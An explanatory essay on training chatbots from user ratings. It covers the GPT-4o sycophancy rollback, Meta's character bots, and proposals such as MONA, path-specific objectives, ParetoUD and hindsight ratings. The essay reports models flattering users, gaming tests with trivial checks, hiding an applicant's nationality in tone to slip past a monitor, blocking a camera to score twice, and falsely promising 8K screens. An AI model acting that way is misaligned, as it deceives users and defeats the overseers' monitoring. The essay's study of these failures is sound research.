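OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-known case of a deployed model being trained partly on real users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, it was clear the model was behaving badly. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI, the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

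OpenAI blamed the shift towards sycophancy on a combination of changes, and thought the thumbs reward had probably amplified it. The update also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally.

OpenAI did not publish a comparison with the same update without the thumbs reward, so nobody outside the company can tell how much difference the reward made. The company says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

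OpenAI also does not say that the model learned to change users' mental states to earn better ratings. In its description of reinforcement learning, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the reward signals score them. No user reacts to those replies, so the company presumably trained a program to predict whether users would give a thumbs-up, as Meta did with hearts. A model can raise such a score by agreeing with what people already think. Even if this made people angrier or more impulsive, the training described would not have rewarded the model for effects that appeared weeks later.

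Users' approval also influenced the decision to release the update. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks didn't test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. A trial that relies on users' reactions is a poor check on a model trained to get good reactions, because flattery can raise the score in both the training and the trial.

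In its first post, OpenAI promised to give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That could penalise flattery that people soon tire of. But the clickbait and addiction examples showed that a longer horizon can remove the incentive for one kind of influence while creating an incentive for another.

### Thumbs and annotators at Meta

A team at Meta decided against using thumbs ratings as a direct reward when it trained the chatbot characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions (Nie, Guan and colleagues, *CharacterFlywheel*, 2026). The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also trained programs to predict users' reactions, including thumbs-up, but found the predictions too easy to exploit.

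Users tended to press the thumbs-up after the final answer but not after a clarifying question, so the predictor undervalued clarifying questions. Users also pressed it at the end of conversations, where pleasantries are common. Nie and colleagues say this reproduces ChatGPT's sycophancy problem, though OpenAI's two posts don't mention ratings at the end of conversations.

The predictors also relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages. Meta's training scores only the final reply, and every candidate reply follows the same earlier messages, so this flaw matters less there. If training covered whole conversations, it would reward the assistant for putting the user in a good mood early. Nie and colleagues kept the thumbs predictor only to help select examples for an earlier stage of training.

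Although Meta chose annotators, it still aimed to make people use the characters more, and most new versions did so in week-long live tests. The share of replies with a positive tone rose from about 45% to 60%. Nie and colleagues didn't measure whether the characters manipulated anyone.

No published experiment seems to have trained one model on real participants' ratings and another on real outsiders' ratings, then compared how much the two manipulate users. Zhang, Xie and colleagues made a similar comparison with simulated users by replacing the emotion score with a judge's rating. Han and colleagues came closest with real users by training three models with different weights on predicted hearts. But they kept the rewards based on annotators' judgements in all three, and they measured hearts, tone, helpfulness and safety, not manipulation.

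Meta already collects much of the data for such an experiment. Some of Nie and colleagues' annotators read finished conversations, while others chatted with a character and judged its replies as they went. The latest version of the reward model predicted 74.6% of the readers' choices and 65.0% of the choices made by those who chatted. The gap could come from moods not recorded in the log, from the chatting annotators knowing what they had wanted from the character, or from their choices being less consistent. Nie and colleagues trained on both kinds of judgement together, so we can't tell from their results whether a model trained on only one would have flattered people more.

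## Ways of scoring that stop paying for changes in the person

If Meta trained its characters only on the choices of annotators who read finished conversations, a user's mood could no longer affect the reward through the user's own rating. It could still affect the reward through the user's words in the log and the user's later requests. Researchers have proposed several scoring methods that block one or more of these three paths. These methods change what earns reward, whereas a judge's veto only removes some conversations from the training data.

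### Fixed user turns and hidden replies

One version of Jin and colleagues' method scores single replies to user turns written before training. Scoring this way blocks all three paths because nobody answers the new reply. This kind of scoring doesn't help if the reply wins over the judge, or if the scorer is a reward model trained on participants' ratings.

Scoring single replies in logged conversations teaches the policy nothing about what its replies lead to. Suppose a user asks for a cover letter without naming the job. If the assistant guesses the job, its letter is suitable half the time. If it asks first, its next message contains a suitable letter 90% of the time. A judge who checks only the current reply for a suitable letter gives the guess 0.5 on average and the question 0. The user messages in logged conversations also respond to a different assistant, so the policy practises on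 conversations that its own replies might never produce.

A developer who wants to train on whole conversations could let users reply live, then delete everything the users wrote after the opening request before a judge reads the log. This would remove the thanks that rewarded the assistant for praising the faulty budget. But the assistant's own messages can still reveal how the user reacted. A judge who reads "I'm glad that put your mind at rest" would infer that the user was pleased, and the assistant could write it even if the user wasn't. The judge would need instructions to ignore such remarks. Even with the replies deleted, the assistant could still gain by influencing what users ask for later, for example by talking the van owner out of asking for a wiring diagram.

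Users' replies also contain facts the judge needs. The man with the leaking boiler may write back that the pressure has dropped again. Suppose a judge who can't see replies passes plausible but useless advice 90% of the time, and half of the users who receive such advice report that it failed. A judge who reads and believes these reports would pass it only 45% of the time. Deleting only expressions of feeling would keep these reports, but it would also keep mistaken claims that users believe are facts, such as a user's insistence that her two salaries are separate.

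### No credit for later scores

A myopic learner adjusts each message to raise only that message's reward, r_t. In the van example, the accurate answer then scores higher than the discouraging one. But a myopic learner scored only on the letter would never ask what the job was.

*MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", addresses this by having an overseer add a score for how useful the message is likely to be later. The policy then maximises

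r_t + approval_t

If the overseer expects the question about the job to lead to a suitable letter and gives it 0.9, asking scores higher than guessing. Asking still scores higher if she underestimates the benefit and gives the question 0.6. Because the foresight comes from the overseer, training rewards planning ahead only when she can see why the plan would help.

The researchers, at Google DeepMind, compared this method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests were rewarded for being correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The ordinary learner wrote correct but trivial tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then wrote code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned more reward than the myopic learner,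 but its code did worse on separate, better tests.

The second setting involved loan applications. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The model first rewrote each application without the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then decided from the rewritten text alone. The ordinary learner conveyed nationality through tone, which the monitor didn't detect. It described a Welsh applicant's debts as very low relative to her income, but warned that an English applicant with identical finances had very little to spare. The myopic learner's decisions didn't depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as possible without that information.

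In the third setting, a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. With a long enough horizon, it learned to obstruct a camera with one block so that it could score twice, but the fully myopic agent didn't. When the researchers made the approval scores less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons gave good performance without the cheating.

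These settings are good evidence that a learner that gets no credit for later scores doesn't learn to take actions that raise them, but none of the settings has a user whose mental state could change. The loan task is the closest to persuasion, since the tone of one message influences whoever reads it next.

The approval must not depend on what actually happens after the message. In another version of the loan task, the researchers had a frozen model make the decision from the rewritten application and used that decision as the approval score. The learner went back to conveying nationality through tone. Bo and colleagues' reward for emotional support also depends on what happens after the reply. That suits an assistant meant to change how people feel, but it gives the model credit for later effects, which a myopic method is supposed to remove.

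Flattery within a single reply still earns reward. *MONA* states that the method can't solve this kind of sycophancy, and its theorem leaves the model an incentive to convince the overseer that a message will turn out well. The researchers advise keeping each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately, which in a conversation may mean writing short replies.

They don't recommend the method for current systems, because it gives up good plans that no overseer would have approved in advance. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo against Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant.

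### Scoring by the person as they were at the start

Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. Changes in the user's opinions then no longer affect the reward. The recommender still has an incentive to raise predicted clicks, so it continues to offer posts that suit the user.

Everitt and colleagues suggest keeping the recommender's influence out of the predictions by training the prediction model on how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it individually. This removes the effect of earlier posts but not the effect a post has while the user is reading it. For a conversation, the equivalent would be a model that predicts how the user would have rated each message at the start of the conversation. Its inputs could include the user's opening request and history but not the later replies, because those would make the predictions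 depend on the user's changed state. Such a model also wouldn't stop the assistant from steering the user towards requests that earn higher predicted ratings.

Path-specific objectives, which Farquhar and colleagues propose, are more general. The designer chooses a default action, such as leaving the subject alone, and works out what mental state the person would have been in after it. The agent then chooses the action a with the highest expected score, as follows:

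E[score if the agent does a, but the mental state is as it would be after the default]

Suppose the user with the faulty budget would be pleased with probability 0.5 if the assistant didn't comment on it. At v = 0.7, with her feelings held at that default, the scores are

correct: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65

praise: 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35

Her feelings now add 0.35 to both scores, so the assistant gains nothing by pleasing her, and the correction scores higher for any v below 1.

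This works only if someone who knows about the extra salary judges the quality. The rater's mental state also includes her beliefs, and she starts out believing the budget is right. If she judges the quality while still holding that belief, she gives praise 1 and the correction 0, and the two totals swap. A reward based on the person's starting state therefore favors responses that leave their original errors uncorrected.

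Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to estimate the default state. The designer can simulate what would happen under a policy they trust, use a rule for how such states usually change, or assume the state doesn't change. Everitt and colleagues' predicted clicks are an example of the last. Simulation is the most principled but the hardest, since experiments generally can't measure these effects over more than one step. A developer could at least try this objective with a simulated user whose mental state can be reset.

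The objective removes the incentive to cause a change in a person, but not the incentive to exploit one that has already happened. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, an agent is rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The reward is 1 by the long route and 10 by the short route, but a person is standing in the way on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in. An agent whose objective treats the person as still standing there takes the long route, but if it pushes the person in by accident, it then takes the short route. A shopping assistant trained like this would have no incentive to frighten a customer, but might still sell more to one who was already frightened.

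Farquhar and colleagues also tested the objective in a simulated recommender, where users came to like whatever they saw and came back more often after good recommendations. They removed the incentive to change users' tastes but kept the incentive to build loyalty, reasoning that a system may fairly earn loyalty through good service. Tastes then drifted more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. Tastes still drifted because accurate recommendations kept showing users the same topics, and even random recommendations caused some drift.

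### Choosing whose standards count

The DR-MDP of Carroll and colleagues shows what happens when the reward uses the person's earlier standards. *Initial reward* scores every step by the standards θ₀ that the person held at the start:

U_initial = Σ_{t=0}^{H−1} R_{θ₀}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

If Bob starts as his ordinary self, the best policy is never to show him conspiracy theories. If he starts as a believer, the best policy is to show him nothing else, and to win him back if he ever stops believing. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the preferences of Charlie, who endorses unhealthy ways of thinking when training begins. The chatbot would encourage that thinking even if he was about to question it.

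Initial reward can also lead a policy to change the person's standards. The best policy by the original standards of Derek, the reluctant poet, pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he then scores each step at −10. Because the reward never uses his new standards, it gives his unhappiness with poetry no weight, and by Everitt and colleagues' test the system has no incentive to cause it. The unhappiness is a side effect of fulfilling his ambition.

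*Natural shifts reward* avoids some lock-in by using the standards the person would have held at each step if the system had done nothing. If Charlie would have outgrown his unhealthy thinking by himself, the chatbot's later replies would have to satisfy the healthier Charlie. This doesn't help Derek, who would have kept wanting to be a poet. It also doesn't allow the system to help someone improve more than they would have without it.

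*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Carroll and three other researchers, had applied a similar idea to recommenders. Before deployment, they estimated how a recommender would change users' preferences, defined which shifts counted as safe, and penalised the recommender for causing others. The penalised recommenders stayed significantly closer to the safe shifts than the unpenalised recommenders did. The method uses data on users' behaviour to learn how preferences change, but the designer has to supply a model of how someone with given preferences chooses. Such a model is easier to supply for a list of posts than for a conversation, where the user can type anything.

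A stricter approach, *constrained real-time reward*, scores each step by the person's standards at that time, but considers only policies under which those standards develop exactly as they would have without the system. In each of Carroll and colleagues' five worked examples, the best policy they list under this rule is the default, which is to show ordinary news in the news recommender example and to do nothing in the others.

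Their own proposal, ParetoUD, allows influence if every version of the person approves of the result. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD") if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(do nothing) for every reachable θ

where EU_θ is the expected total score by the standards θ. Among the policies that pass, ParetoUD picks one that no other passing policy beats by some standards without doing worse by others.

This works well for the user who becomes a generous rater when the assistant compliments her but prefers plain replies in both states. Suppose silence scores 0 by both her ordinary and her generous standards. Ten plain replies then score 50 by the ordinary standards and 250 by the generous ones, and no other policy scores as high by either. ParetoUD therefore chooses plain replies, while real-time and final reward both favoured compliments.

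When a person's different selves disagree, few policies are acceptable to all of them. Ordinary Bob objects to every conspiracy theory, so the system must leave him alone. The tired client objects to every nudge from her personal trainer, so the trainer can't push her to exercise. ParetoUD selects the default policy in four of the five examples. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is unambiguously good, designers should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

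### Asking after the consequences are known

Asking for the rating later still lets the person's changed state affect the score, but gives them time to find out what happened. The other proposals try to prevent the changed state from affecting the score at all.

Delaying the rating helps only if enough people find out the truth in the meantime. Suppose praise convinces the user that her budget is right. At v = 0.7, she gives the praise an average rating of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86 that day, while a correction gets 0.51. Now suppose the company asks a month later, and that if she has discovered the mistake by then, she gives the praise 0 for quality and is pleased with probability only 0.1, for an average of 0.07. If she has discovered the mistake with probability q, praise averages 0.86 − 0.79q. The correction scores higher once q is above about 0.44, assuming its own rating hasn't changed.

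Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, avoid the wait by simulating the consequences and showing them to the rater. Their model gives the user a hidden internal state z after the conversation. An immediate rating depends on what the user believes about the world:

immediate value = Σ_s b(s | z) · EU(s, z)

Here s is the real situation, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, b is the user's belief about it, and EU is how well things will go for the user. An assistant can raise this value by making the user too optimistic. Rating with hindsight replaces b with a distribution from a separate world model that isn't given the conversation, so the assistant's claims can't alter the predicted outcome. Even if that model makes mistakes, the assistant can't use the conversation to influence them. The state z still matters because it affects what the user decides to buy, as it should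 in shopping advice.

The researchers trained two versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as a shopping assistant. A larger language model supplied the ratings, before learning the outcome for one version and after learning it for the other. They tested both versions with 200 people, who had to find a product that met a given requirement. Participants rated the assistant after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. True utility was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable one.

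| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The first ratings were almost the same for both versions, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer either one. But people advised by the first version did worse on average than if they had bought nothing. In one example, a model trained on immediate ratings told a customer that two products had 8K resolution when none did.

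This is strong evidence that hindsight removes the reward for false promises when buyers can check them. But the experiment assigned participants their requirements, so the assistant couldn't change what they wanted. If it could, a later rating might reward the change, as final reward does for Bob. People who bought nothing also learned nothing new before their second rating, so such ratings wouldn't show that an assistant had talked someone out of a good purchase.

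*MONA* argues against using hindsight for future systems much more capable than people, because rewarding outcomes can reward a plan that the rater doesn't understand. This happened when the frozen model's decisions supplied the approval for the loan summaries. The results favour hindsight for a shopping assistant, since the main danger there is a false claim that the rater believes at first. The argument for approval is stronger when an assistant can produce good-looking outcomes in ways that nobody would notice.

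The table compares how the main designs handle the three paths. "Cut" means the current user's changed state no longer affects the reward through that path.

| Way of scoring | The person's own rating | The user's words | The user's later requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single replies to fixed user turns | Cut | Cut | Cut |
| Outside judge who can't see the user's replies | Cut | Cut, unless the assistant repeats them | Open |
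| No credit for later scores | Open within a single reply | Open if the score uses the user's next message | Cut |
| Predicted ratings from the person at the start | Cut | Cut if the predictor can't read later replies | Open |
| Path-specific objective | Cut if the default state is right | Cut if the default state is right | Cut if the default state is right |
| Rating after the consequences | Open, but the rater knows more | Open if an outside rater reads them | Open |

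### Paying for good changes

Cutting a path also removes the reward for good changes that would have come through it. A path-specific objective that holds a pupil's whole mental state at its default gives proper teaching and false reassurance the same test score, because it calculates the score as if he had learned nothing.

The designer could hold the pupil's confidence fixed and let his knowledge change, much as Farquhar and colleagues protected tastes but not loyalty. Teaching would then score 0.7 and reassurance 0.2, as in the earlier tutoring example. This requires separating knowledge from confidence, which is difficult if a pupil who loses confidence also stops practising.

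An outside judge can still reward a tutor for an explanation that would teach most pupils. But if she can't see this pupil's replies, she can't tell that he is lost, so she can't reward the tutor for noticing and trying another explanation. Similarly, she can reward comforting words for being kind and sensible, but not for having helped this person.

When a person's standards stay the same, the reward can use them. Initial reward and ParetoUD can both reward an assistant for calming the woman who is nervous before an interview, provided that her calmness counts as part of the outcome she judges and not only as part of her mental state when she judges it.

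Alice's diet is a harder case. If she thinks it over and sensibly decides that her rules were too strict, initial reward still penalises the assistant for ordering the meal she now wants. ParetoUD rules the order out if her first-day self would object. A rating a month later would probably be favourable, but it might also be favourable if the assistant had simply soothed her into giving up the diet.
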